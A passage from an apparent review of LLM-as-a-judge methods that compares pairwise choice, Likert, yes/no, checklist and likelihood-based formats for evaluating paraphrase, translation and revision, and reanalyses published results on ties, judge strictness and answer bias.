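| Nile to English | Llama 3 | Choice | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Nile to English | Llama 3 | Likert | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Scientific revision | Phi-4 | Choice | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Scientific revision | Phi-4 | Likert | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Scientific revision | Llama 3 | Choice | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Scientific revision | Llama 3 | Likert | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

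Likert leads by about 20 points in pairwise accuracy on Nile and trails by 8 to 15 points on revision. The winners are the same when measured by kappa. With several hundred comparisons, the gaps on Nile are far too large to be sampling noise, and both judges show the same pattern, so the reversal is probably real.

Cramér's V reverses the winner in every case, though by small margins. Because V measures only association, a judge that names a winner whenever people see a tie can still have a high V if it usually picks the right winner in the remaining pairs. By this measure, the direct choices on Nile carried at least as much information about human preferences as the Likert grades did, but they had the wrong number of ties.

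Likert's lead on Nile is also less impressive next to the older measures. METEOR, which counts matching words with some allowance for synonyms and word endings, and BERTScore both reached a pairwise accuracy of 0.68 on the same comparisons, each with its own tie threshold. Neither was much use for deciding whether a Nile translation was correct. METEOR's best cut-off, by the team's criterion, accepted every translation. If a measure that can't tell good translations from bad ones nearly matches the best Likert judge, a good part of that judge's 0.69 could come from predicting the right number of ties.

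### The revision study on its own

Jourdan and colleagues had compared choice and Likert prompts before Lemesle and colleagues used their data. Their judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3, and Mistral 7B. Each of the 516 instances gave three comparisons between revisions, or 1,548 in all. Averaged over the five judges, pairwise accuracy was 0.564 for direct choices and 0.436 for Likert grades, compared with 0.33 for random answers. V was nearly the same for both, at 0.244 for choices and 0.240 for Likert grades.

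The later paper reused these outputs, so its revision results for Llama 3 are not an independent replication. Phi-4 is the only judge it added on this task.

Jourdan and colleagues noticed that the Likert judges declared too many ties. People called 15% of the comparisons a tie. The figures for each judge, with the accuracies as Lemesle and colleagues report them, show how closely the two problems go together:

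| Judge | Ties, choice | Ties, Likert | Accuracy, choice | Accuracy, Likert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 57% | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6% | 45% | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3% | 43% | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | under 1% | 35% | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 22% | 0.59 | 0.54 |

GPT-4o had the fewest Likert ties and lost only 5 points when it graded revisions instead of choosing between them, while Mistral 7B had the most ties and lost 20. The Likert prompt showed the judge one revision at a time and asked how much it agreed with statements about it, such as whether it had correctly addressed the instruction. If both revisions had, they could easily tie at 4 or 5.

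When the Likert grades differed, they favored the preferred revision more often than the direct choices did. This somewhat overstates the advantage of Likert grades, because a judge that calls the difficult comparisons ties is measured only on the easier ones.

The team also sorted the comparisons by difficulty, using the annotators' answers:

- In 530 easy cases, one revision followed the instruction and the other did not.
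- In 214 medium cases, both followed it but only one was acceptable.
- In 575 hard cases, both were acceptable and the annotator simply preferred one.

Direct choices reached an accuracy of 0.821 on the easy cases, better than any other method. On the medium cases, measures of similarity to the author's own revision did better than the LLM judges. No method worked well on the hard cases. If 0.821 is the average over the judges, their overall accuracy of 0.564 means they got only about half of the medium and hard cases right, as expected by chance. So the choice format's lead comes largely from the easy cases, in which one model had ignored the instruction. Two faithful translations that differ in a nuance are more like the hard cases.

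The choice prompt also asked for a separate yes/no verdict on whether each revision was acceptable. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators on 76–77% of these verdicts, and Mistral 7B on 63%. This is the closest result to a yes/no test on the revision data, but it doesn't test the yes/no format on its own, because the judge saw both revisions when it gave the verdicts. Jourdan and colleagues also didn't convert the verdicts into preferences and compare them with the other formats.

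Some errors persisted whichever format the judge used. Llama 3 70B ranked Mistral 7B's revisions first among those of six models in both its direct choices and its Likert grades, although people ranked them fifth. Mistral had changed the text the most, and Jourdan and colleagues suspect that LLM judges prefer heavier editing. GPT-4o also ranked Mistral too high in its direct choices, placing it second, but its Likert grades put Mistral fifth, as people had. A format can therefore be worse on individual comparisons and still rank a particular system closer to where people rank it.

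### Why did the order reverse?

Neither paper explains the reversal. Two explanations fit the published figures, and what follows is inference from those figures.

A judge may do best in the format that produced the human labels. The Likert judge did better on Nile, where people gave scores, and the choice judge did better on revision, where people chose. There, the choice judge even answered nearly the same questions as the annotators, in the same order. Some mismatch is also to be expected when the formats differ, since people's average ratings matched people's choices only 76% of the time in the study of translationese described earlier.

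But two facts count against this explanation. MUSHRA raters see several versions of an item together, so the people who scored the Nile translations were also comparing them, while the Likert judge saw them one at a time. The team's own likelihood score also grades one candidate at a time, yet its pairwise accuracy on revision was 0.61 with either model, higher than both the choice and the Likert prompts. If grades were badly suited to labels that came from choices, this score should have done poorly too.

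The other possibility is that the datasets differ in how often people saw a tie. For revision, the share is 15%. Lemesle and colleagues don't give the share for Nile, but it can apparently be inferred from BLEU's results. A Nile rule and its English translation share almost no sequences of words, so BLEU gives every translation a score of zero, and every comparison is a tie. Its kappa is exactly 0 and its V is undefined, as expected from a measure that always returns the same answer. If BLEU did tie everything, its pairwise accuracy of 0.43 must be the share of comparisons that people also rated as ties.

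A judge that always names a winner gets every tie wrong, so it could be right on at most 57% of the comparisons on Nile and 85% on revision. The choice judges rarely answered "tie" on revision. If the same was true on Nile, their accuracy of 0.47 there means they named the right winner in about 82% of the comparisons that had one. The equivalent figures on revision are about 62% for Phi-4 and 69% for Llama 3. This would mean that the choice format worked better on Nile than on revision, and that its low accuracy on Nile was due to how ties were scored.

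The effect is reversed for a Likert judge. Two guests-and-files translations that both deserve a 5 will both get a 5, and on Nile people often agreed that neither was better. On revision people usually had a preference, so most of the judge's ties were errors. Tie calibration can't correct these errors, because it can turn small differences into ties but can't break existing ties.

On revision, the five judges' Likert grades tied on an average of 40% of the comparisons. By a rough calculation, breaking those ties with a coin toss would have raised average accuracy from 0.44 to about 0.55 if the judges' ties coincided with human ties only as often as chance would predict. If a quarter of the judges' ties were also human ties, accuracy would have risen to only 0.49. Direct choices scored 0.56, so the ties account for a large part of the gap, and possibly for nearly all of it.

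Further evidence comes from Jourdan and colleagues' test of adding the author's own revision to the prompt as a reference. Average accuracy barely changed for the choice format (0.564 without the reference, 0.563 with it), but rose from 0.436 to 0.457 for the Likert format. Each of these Likert judges' accuracy moved in the opposite direction to its share of ties. Llama 3 70B went from 43% ties to 27%, and its accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.50. GPT-4o mini went from 45% to 24%, and its accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.51. Mistral 7B went from 57% to 65%, and its accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.28. The human labels were the same throughout. The reference may also have helped the judges understand the task, but that would probably have improved the choices as well.

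The tie explanation therefore has more support, and unlike the other explanation, it also accounts for the results with V. The other explanation remains possible because the two datasets differ in both the form of their labels and their share of ties. Rescoring both formats on only the comparisons in which people had a preference could largely separate the two explanations, and it would need no new answers from the models.

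### What else differed between the formats

No dataset has scores for all three formats on the same measure. Lemesle and colleagues did not run the preference test on yes/no verdicts, though they could have done so on Nile by converting the verdicts into preferences. The verdicts might have done rather well, because the human preferences included so many ties. The team also could have turned the Likert grades for Nile into verdicts with a cut-off at 4 and compared them directly with the 0.81 from the yes/no prompt, but did not.

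The prompts also differ in more than answer format. Only the yes/no prompts include worked examples. The printed Likert prompt for Nile mentions a reference that it doesn't supply, which could have confused the judge or lowered its grades. Likert still had the best agreement on Nile, so this flaw can't explain its lead there, though correcting the prompt might have increased it.

The printed English prompt for the French pairs begins by asking whether two sentences mean the same thing, but ends by asking whether they "express the same network policy", a question that belongs to the Nile task. If the judges received that question, the French result would be hard to trust. Lemesle and colleagues also ran a version written entirely in French, which ends with the correct question. Accuracy was the same with both prompts, at 0.74 for Phi-4 and 0.71 for Llama 3. Llama 3's recall rose from 0.48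 to 0.57 with the French prompt, with almost no change in precision. So either the mistake occurred only in the printed version or it had little effect on overall accuracy.

A more general limitation is that each format had essentially one wording per task. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested several models with only one prompt and would have liked to vary it. If another wording of the Likert statements had spread the grades more widely, there would have been fewer ties and the result on revision might have been different. Showing that the format is responsible for the differences in agreement would take several prompts for each format.

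For the revision data, Jourdan and colleagues had several researchers annotate the same items, then kept the researchers who agreed best with one another. This makes the human labels more consistent but may also favor one shared taste, and the team mentions the annotators' similar background as a possible source of bias. On Nile, the Llama judge was assessing translations by a Llama model. It accepted about as many of them as Phi-4 did, so the yes/no results show no sign that it favored its own family.

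All of the judges are models from 2023 and 2024, and it is unclear how much the comparison between formats would change with current models, which are far more capable. GPT-4o tied less often than the other Likert judges and had the smallest gap between the two formats, so a stronger judge might reduce the gap further, but it would not remove the ceiling on a judge that must always name a winner.

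### A similar comparison in web search

*Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) compared all three formats on the same search results. GPT-4o judged documents' relevance to a query by giving a yes/no verdict, giving a grade from 0 to 3, or choosing between two documents, which it did twice with the order swapped. The human labels were grades, and the test used only pairs of documents in different human categories, so there were no human ties to match. Pairwise choices agreed with the human order most often, 91% of the time for the best documents against irrelevant ones and 71% for the best against merely acceptable ones. Grades agreed 79% of the time on the easier comparison, and yes/no verdicts tied in 77% of the harder ones. This fits the tie explanation and goes against the idea that a judge does best in the format of the human labels. But when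 the same judgements were used to rank whole search systems, yes/no verdicts and grades did better. Their rankings had Kendall correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 with the human ranking over three yearly datasets, compared with 0.82 to 0.91 for pairwise choices. The human ranking was itself based on grades, which may have helped the grades and verdicts, and relevance to a query is a looser relation than equivalence of meaning.

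## How strict is a yes/no judge?

In the tests by Lemesle and colleagues, Phi-4 rejected half of the French paraphrases but only 12% of the correct Nile translations. A simple way to explain such differences is to suppose that the judge rates the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1 and answers "Yes" if the rating reaches some cut-off. Neither number appears in the answer. The prompt sets the cut-off only implicitly, through words such as "same meaning" and any worked examples, and the judge's training determines whatever the prompt leaves open.

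Take 100 invented sentence pairs, of which human raters call 40 paraphrases and 60 not:

| Hidden similarity | Paraphrases | Non-paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 22 | 2 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 0.7 | 4 | 44 |

The same judge, with the same similarities, gives these results at three cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Leniency |
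|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 16 | 4 | 80% |

Accuracy barely changes, because each step down lets in about as many false paraphrases as real ones, but precision and recall change a great deal. The last column shows leniency, which *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) defines as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances.

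Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a better judge would make fewer errors at every cut-off. Which kind of error is worse depends on the job. Someone filtering training data can probably accept losing some real paraphrases. If a plagiarism checker passes its finds to a human reader, letting in some false matches is better than missing real ones.

A language model may not compute anything like a single similarity score. The cut-off model is still useful to the extent that changing the prompt shifts verdicts mostly in one direction, which can be tested.

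### How the wording moves the cut-off

The PARAPHRASUS benchmark by Michail and colleagues measures the two kinds of error separately. It sorts 43,976 sentence pairs from ten datasets into three challenges:

- "Classify" has 16,068 pairs from three datasets that mix paraphrases with non-paraphrases, including PAWS-X, a version of PAWS in several languages.
- "Minimize" has 27,141 pairs from five datasets and no paraphrases at all, so every "Yes" is an error. The sentences are related, but they contradict each other, say different things or have low similarity ratings.
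- "Maximize" has 767 pairs from two datasets, all treated as paraphrases, so every "No" is an error. Some come from the guidelines for a notation that gives sentences with the same meaning the same graph. The rest are sentences rewritten for different reading levels.

The team put the three wordings mentioned earlier to Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. They then repeated the test with four worked examples from PAWS, two positive and two negative, at the top of the prompt. These are the error rates, averaged over the datasets in each challenge:

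| Are the sentences ...? | Examples | Classify | Minimize (wrong acceptances) | Maximize (wrong rejections) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "paraphrases" | None | 41.5% | 9.3% | 11.8% |
| "semantically equivalent" | None | 41.4% | 1.2% | 41.0% |
| "expressing the same content" | None | 39.1% | 1.6% | 36.4% |
| "paraphrases" | Four | 39.0% | 2.1% | 31.6% |
| "semantically equivalent" | Four | 40.3% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
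| "expressing the same content" | Four | 39.7% | 0.8% | 48.2% |

Much as in the invented example, the error rate on mixed pairs stays between 39% and 42%, while the share of real paraphrases that the model rejects ranges from 12% to 48%. The model's strictness also varied with the wording on a single set of pairs, the PAWS training data, in which 44% of the pairs are paraphrases. When the team had the model relabel this data, it accepted 79% of the pairs under "paraphrases", 59% under "semantically equivalent" and 56% under "expressing the same content".

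The effect of a wording is hard to predict. Michail and colleagues expected "semantically equivalent" to be strict and "expressing the same content" to be moderately strict. They were right about the first, but the second was almost as strict without examples and the strictest of all with them. Adding examples to "paraphrases" cut wrong acceptances from 9.3% to 2.1% but nearly tripled wrong rejections, even though half the examples were positive and half negative. PAWS pairs share most of their words, so the negative examples may have taught the model that a small difference is enough for a "No".

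Michail and colleagues weight the three challenges equally, which gives the plain "paraphrases" question the lowest average error rate, 20.9%. Other weights would put a different prompt first. Suppose someone searches 10,000 pairs, 500 of which are paraphrases, and the benchmark's error rates hold. The "paraphrases" question would find about 441 of the paraphrases but wrongly accept 884 other pairs, so two out of three acceptances would be wrong. The "semantically equivalent" question would find only 295 paraphrases but wrongly accept 114 pairs.

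The strictness of the human labels also matters. MRPC, one of the "classify" datasets, takes its pairs from the web, and non-specialist raters accepted 67% of them. The "paraphrases" question had an error rate of 24% on MRPC, compared with 46% for "semantically equivalent". On the 338 very similar pairs that Michail and colleagues labelled strictly themselves, the order reversed, and the error rates were 56% for "paraphrases" and 38% for "semantically equivalent". A researcher who tested both questions on only one of these datasets would pick the worse one for the other. Even 38% is a poor result, since a judge that always answered "No" would be wrong on only 32% of those pairs.

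Some mistakes have nothing to do with strictness. With all three prompts, the model rejected "The girl was saddened by the disaster" as a paraphrase of "The disaster saddened the girl". With all three, it also accepted a pair in which one sentence says that a threat did not come from sleeper cells and the other calls sleeper cells the only significant threat. If the model rates the contradictory pair as closer in meaning than the active/passive pair, no cut-off can get both right. But in 92% of the cases where at least one prompt led to an error, another led to the right answer.

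Llama 3 8B is far behind today's models, and the team ran it in a compressed form, so these error rates are a poor guide to a current judge's. A much newer test gives some evidence on whether current judges still differ in strictness.

### Accurate judges that err in opposite directions

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten models from 2025 and 2026 as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. For the yes/no task, they took 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer them. Each judge saw the question, Gemini's answer and the verified answer, and had to say whether Gemini's answer was correct. The researchers tested every combination of model, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort, which made 60 designs.

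This test covers answer matching rather than paraphrase. The judge has to recognize, for example, that two expressions give the same value, and most pairs leave little room for degrees of similarity. But the judge must still give a yes/no verdict on whether one text agrees with another, and that verdict can depend on how strictly the judge reads them.

Accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3% across the designs. Leniency varied far more. Each level of prompt detail produced 12,000 verdicts, and the number of errors of each kind can be worked out from the published shares:

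| Prompt | Errors | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 406 | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short, with four examples | 386 | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long, with rules and 14 examples | 475 | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

The long prompts removed about a quarter of the wrong acceptances and tripled the wrong rejections. So leniency fell from 81.3% to 52.4% mostly because the judges rejected more correct answers. Leniency is the share of errors that are wrong acceptances, so it can fall either when a judge catches more mistakes or when it rejects more correct answers.

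The cut-off model fits these results fairly well. Compared with the minimal prompt, the long one switched 2.5% of verdicts from "correct" to "incorrect" and 0.6% the other way. A pure change of cut-off would switch none from "incorrect" to "correct", but models vary somewhat from run to run. The cut-off model fits DeepSeek V4 Pro less well. The long prompt raised its wrong rejections from 4 to 54 without reducing its wrong acceptances, which went from 19 to 22.

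The long prompt's instructions, rather than its length, may have made the judges stricter. Under that prompt, a single critical error makes the whole response false, and the reasoning must be sound even when the final answer matches. A judge that follows these instructions will reject a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. The minimal prompt doesn't include these requirements, so the two prompts arguably set different tasks. A long prompt that spelled out which differences to forgive might well have made the judges more lenient.

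The choice of model affected strictness even more than the prompt did. Wrong acceptances made up 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 214 errors but only 41% of GPT-5.6 Terra's 158. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini may have favored answers from a model by the same company. Lowering the reasoning effort did not meaningfully change accuracy or leniency.

To calculate accuracy, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the correct label wherever at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed on an item, and labelled only the other 47 items by hand. So on the 429 items where all the designs agreed, every judge was counted as correct, even if all of them had misread the answer. Average accuracy on the 47 disputed items was 64.4%, and those items account for 1,004 of the 1,267 errors. Paraphrase has many borderline cases, so it may have a larger share of disputed items.

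### Do models lean towards "no"?

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a habit known as acquiescence bias. A model with a fixed lean towards "yes" or "no" would shift the cut-off on every question, regardless of the texts.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this bias. The nine tasks used legal text, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Braun asked each question in several forms. For a contract clause, the neutral form asked what kind of clause it was, "Valid" or "Void". Other forms were "Is this clause valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

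In English, all five models gave more answers equivalent to "Void" when the neutral question was turned into a yes/no question, with increases of between 31% and 203%. Braun also reports that most of the models answered "no" more often to the question about disagreeing, where "no" means that the clause is valid. The paper concludes that models have a bias towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

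The published counts don't support the last step very well. Here are the answers that reject the first option ("Valid", in the example), out of 3,394 English questions in each form:

| Judge | Neutral: second option | "Is it ...?": "No" | "Do you disagree ...?": "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,391 | 2,004 |
| Mistral Small | 690 | 2,088 | 2,660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 996 | 1,789 |
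| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 3,125 |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,918 |

Every model rejected the first option more often than in the neutral form, whether rejecting it required a "no" or a "yes". Braun compared the "no" answers to the question about disagreeing with the neutral answers for the second option, but a "no" to that question favors the first option. A consistent model would have answered "no" as often as it chose the first option in the neutral form. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times in the neutral form but answered "no" 1,390 times. A tendency not to confirm statements explains these totals better than a bias toward "no".

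Other explanations are possible. Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" 2,003 times to the plain question and 2,004 times to the one about disagreeing, as it might if it ignored the word "disagree". The neutral form also always listed the option corresponding to "yes" first. If the models tended to pick the first option, removing the list would look like a shift towards "no".

The pattern doesn't hold in other languages either. In Polish, Gemma's negative answers rose from 144 to 916 with the yes/no question, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 29%. The German results were just as mixed. Braun used one prompt for each form, and all the models are from 2024 or early 2025.

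A lean towards "no" can raise or lower a judge's accuracy, depending on the mistakes it already makes. On a confidentiality task, Mistral Small wrongly accepted 48% of the items in the neutral form, and a stricter form made it more accurate. On a non-compete task, Llama 3.3 70B had only 2% wrong acceptances, so a stricter form could do little except add wrong rejections, and accuracy fell.

In translation, there is evidence that yes/no judges lean toward "yes" instead. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LITRANSPROQA*, put many candidate questions about literary translations to GPT-4o-mini. It said "yes" 97% of the time when asked whether a translation kept the same meaning and intent as the original, and 96% of the time when asked whether the core meaning survived without unnecessary additions or omissions. Most of those answers may have been right, since even a clumsy translation can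 convey the core meaning, but questions that nearly every translation passes do little to distinguish better translations from worse ones.

These results give no reason to expect yes/no judges to be consistently too strict or too lenient. The same judge can be too strict for one question and too lenient for another, so its acceptance rate on a sample with known labels is a better guide than any general rule.

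### Splitting the question

If a broad question leaves the cut-off vague, one remedy is to ask several narrow questions and add up the answers. For the pharmacy sentence, a list might read:

1. Is the candidate about the same shop?
2. Does it refer to Saturdays and no other days?
3. Does it give noon as the time?
4. Does it keep the pharmacy closed before that time and open after it?

"The pharmacy is open until noon on Saturdays" gets "Yes" on the first three questions and "No" on the fourth, for a score of 0.75. The answers show which question it failed, unlike a bare "No" or a 3 out of 5. *AutoChecklist* (2026), which describes a software library for building such checklists, also argues that they avoid the position bias of pairwise choices and the subjectivity of numerical scores.

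The most thorough test of the idea is *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024). The researchers start with the qualities that human raters scored, such as coherence or relevance, and split each into narrower parts by hand. People write a yes/no question for each part, then GPT-4o adds variants and filters out questions that overlap or miss the point. The judge answers the remaining questions, and the score is the unweighted share of "yes" answers. The team found that when a model did the splitting, it often produced questions about the wrong quality, for example by confusing coherence with fluency.

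They compared the checklist method with G-Eval and SEEval, which ask for a Likert-style grade, using 12 judge models on news summaries and replies in conversations. On the summaries, the Spearman correlation with human ratings averaged about 0.40 for G-Eval, 0.41 for SEEval and 0.48 for the checklists. The correlation rose most for weaker or more erratic judges. Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.24 with G-Eval to 0.41 with the checklists, and GPT-4o went from an oddly low 0.32 to 0.50. Judges that already did well improved little, such as GPT-4 Turbo (0.51 to 0.52) and Mistral Large (0.52 to 0.55).

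The larger gain was in consistency. Krippendorff's alpha between the 12 judges on the summaries was 0.09 with G-Eval and 0.48 with checklists. Part of that gain could come from comparing binary answers with grades on a longer scale, although Lee and colleagues report a further analysis in which the format did not explain all of it. The checklists also worked with people. Three annotators who answered the relevance questions for 100 summaries reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.53, which fell only to 0.49 when three large models were added.

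LITRANSPROQA applies the same idea to translation. Zhang and colleagues chose 25 of 45 initial questions, using votes from seven professional translators and a check that the answers varied enough to be informative. The judge answers "yes", "no" or "maybe" to each question, and the score is the average of the answers. They designed it because existing metrics tend to reward mechanical accuracy and rate machine translations of literature above those by experienced professionals. Its results were uneven, with weaker pairwise accuracy on one set of literary translations. The score also covers much more than adequacy, so even a high correlation with human ratings would not show that it detects changes of meaning.

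### What a list can miss

Giving every question equal weight penalizes a fatal error no more than a trivial one. In the pharmacy list, "The pharmacy opens late on Saturdays" also scores 0.75, because it fails only the question about noon. It is vague but true, while "open until noon" is false. Longer lists make the problem worse. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a conversational reply fails one of eight questions, about whether each sentence relates to the topic, and still scores 0.88. The high score was appropriate there, since human raters had given the reply full marks for naturalness, but one such failure could be decisive when judging equivalence of meaning.

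A stricter rule would accept a candidate only if every answer is "yes", but the longer the list, the more often the judge's errors would cause a good candidate to be rejected. If the judge wrongly answers "no" to 5% of questions that deserve a "yes", and these errors are independent, a perfect paraphrase passes a four-question list 81% of the time and a 25-question list 28% of the time. A sensible compromise would be to require a "yes" on a few questions and use the rest for a score, though someone has to choose the required questions.

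Leaving an error out of the list altogether is worse, because nothing in the answers reveals it. Without the fourth pharmacy question, every judge would give "open until noon" a perfect 1, so the judges would agree perfectly on a wrong score. The gain in consistency therefore can't count as a gain in correctness without a separate check against human labels. In a small check on 20 summaries, Lee and colleagues had people fill in the checklists themselves, and the totals correlated at 0.69 with the original human grades. The correlation falls short of 1 partly because raters ordinarily disagree, and perhaps also because the original raters noticed aspects of quality that the questions did not cover.

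Zhang and colleagues dropped both general questions about meaning from LITRANSPROQA because GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" so often. That was reasonable for a score meant to separate good literary translations from better ones, but a translation that reverses one fact could still score well if none of the narrower questions covers that fact.

A separate list of questions for each source text would help, since the questions could name the facts that must be preserved. Writing these lists is only practical if a model does it, and the results are uneven. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that using generated checklists selectively tended to help in pairwise comparison, but helped less consistently when the judge scored texts directly. On one of its datasets, the standard method produced from 1 to 19 questions per item, averaging 4.6. Lee and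 colleagues have not tested their method on translation, and they warn that a single "yes" or "no" becomes too coarse when one half of a long text is good and the other is not.

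## Can the probability of "yes" serve as a grade?

A yes/no verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. Before a language model writes its answer, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of one) in its vocabulary, but the printed answer shows only the selected token. The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" can instead be used to score the same question on a continuous scale.

### From two probabilities to one score

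Lemesle, Chevelu and colleagues (2025), in *Paraphrase Generation Evaluation Powered by an LLM*, proposed such a score under the name ParaPLUIE:

likelihood score = log [ p(Yes | prompt) / p(No | prompt) ]

The prompt contains both sentences and asks whether they mean the same thing. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.60, with the other 0.10 spread over tokens such as "They". The score is log(0.30/0.60), or about −0.69. Lemesle and colleagues call zero the natural threshold because "Yes" and "No" are equally likely at that score. A score of −0.69 is therefore a weak "No". The French version of their 2026 study reports a score of −4.85 for a pair of sentences in which children bolt the cakes down in one and eat them in the other, so "No" was about 128 times as likely as "Yes".

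The same number can be computed from the model's loss, which is the average of −log p over all the tokens in a text. For a prompt of T tokens followed by "Yes", multiplying the loss by the number of tokens gives the total:

(T + 1) × loss(prompt + Yes) = −log p(prompt) − log p(Yes | prompt)

The equation for "No" has the same first term, so subtracting one from the other removes the prompt:

likelihood score = (T + 1) × [loss(prompt + No) − loss(prompt + Yes)]

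If the prompt has 99 tokens and −log p(prompt) is 200, the losses in the example are 2.0051 with "No" and 2.0120 with "Yes". The difference is −0.0069, and multiplying by 100 gives −0.69 again.

Each answer has to be a single token. The probability of a three-token answer is the product of three probabilities, so it would tend to score lower than a one-token answer because of its length. Averaging over the tokens would remove that penalty, but Lemesle and colleagues expect it to pull all the scores towards a similar value. The answer must also come last, so the software has to strip the marker that closes the model's turn. The *Metric Card for ParaPLUIE* describes a built-in check for both conditions.

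"Yes" and "yes" are different tokens, and the formula counts only one of them. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict, then divide the total for "yes" by the sum of both totals. In the example, that gives 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. This share and the likelihood score rank candidates in the same order if they count the same tokens, because the likelihood score is the log odds of the share.

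The score measures how strongly the model favors one answer, not how much of the meaning survives. A judge could be equally certain that "The pharmacy opens late on Saturdays" and "The pharmacy sells umbrellas" both fail, and give each −15. The score works as a grade only if the model becomes less certain of "no" as candidates get closer to the source.

### Tests on English paraphrases

The 2025 paper tested three prompts with Mistral 7B as the judge. The first asked the question directly. The second let the model answer freely, then asked it to summarize its answer as "yes" or "no". The third added six worked examples to the direct question, including some chosen to resemble the direct prompt's mistakes.

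Two of the datasets were MRPC and part of PAWS. Mistral might have seen those in training, so Lemesle and colleagues added three unpublished sets: 146 pairs from an older paraphrase generator, 578 pairs written by Mistral and Llama 2, and 200 pairs that two experts wrote by hand to be easy for people and hard for metrics. One handmade pair is "He can't take the joke" and "He can't take the joker". The table gives accuracy for the prompt with examples, next to the best of five older measures (edit distance, BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore and its variant ParaScore):

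| Pairs | Always the commoner label | Best older measure, fitted threshold | Likelihood score, threshold 0 | Likelihood score, fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 (at −3.25) |
| PAWS | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 (at 5.53) |
| Older generator | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 (at −2.02) |
| Written by LLMs | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 (at −7.53) |
| Handmade | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.89 (at −5.70) |
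| Balanced mix of all five | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 (at 1.29) |

On the mix, one threshold has to work for very different kinds of sentence. The older measures had a threshold fitted to the labels and still scored 13 points below the likelihood score at zero. (An appendix adds a sentence-embedding model, which reached 0.66 on the mix and 0.71 on the handmade pairs, so the lead on the handmade pairs is smaller than the table suggests.)

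The likelihood score also depended much less on surface wording than BERTScore did. Among pairs with the same label, the correlation with edit distance ranged from −0.55 to −0.86 for BERTScore and from 0 to −0.25 for the likelihood score with examples.

The exception is the set written by LLMs, where the score did no better than calling everything a paraphrase. Lemesle and colleagues suspect that the models that write and the models that judge share flaws. The paper didn't test Mistral's written answers, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities add anything to them.

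### Likelihood scores against generated answers

The 2026 study made that comparison on the French, Nile and revision data. Lemesle and colleagues also wrote a prompt for each task and called the family *-PLUIE. The French prompt is a translation of the original question and its examples. The Nile prompt asks whether two sentences "express the same network policy", and the revision prompt asks whether the new paragraph addressed the instruction.

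There is little reason to expect the score to give better verdicts than the ones the model generates. A model that always prints its likelier answer prints "Yes" exactly when the score is above zero, so with identical prompts the two methods would agree on every pair. The prompts in the study differed, but the results were close. On French, Phi-4's F1 was 0.58 with the score thresholded at zero and 0.56 with generated verdicts, and its accuracy was 0.74 with both. On Nile, the generated verdicts did slightly better, with an F1 of 0.87 against 0.85.

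The score should have more to offer when the task is to put candidates in order, because two candidates that both get a "Yes" can still have different scores. These are the pairwise accuracies:

| Task | Judge | Likelihood, task question | Likelihood, paraphrase question | Pairwise choice | Likert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nile to English | Phi-4 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Nile to English | Llama 3 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
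| Scientific revision | Phi-4 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Scientific revision | Llama 3 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

A likelihood score is highest in every row. On revision, Phi-4's 0.61 is higher than the 0.59 from direct choices by GPT-4o, a much stronger model. The lead on Nile is less secure. Cohen's kappa there is between 0.40 and 0.43 for the likelihood scores, compared with 0.41 and 0.44 for the Likert grades, and BERTScore's pairwise accuracy is 0.68.

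Ties probably explain part of the advantage, as they did between choices and Likert grades. Likelihood scores almost never tie on their own, so tie calibration can fit their share of ties to the human labels more freely than it can for the other two formats. This matters less on revision, where human ties were rare.

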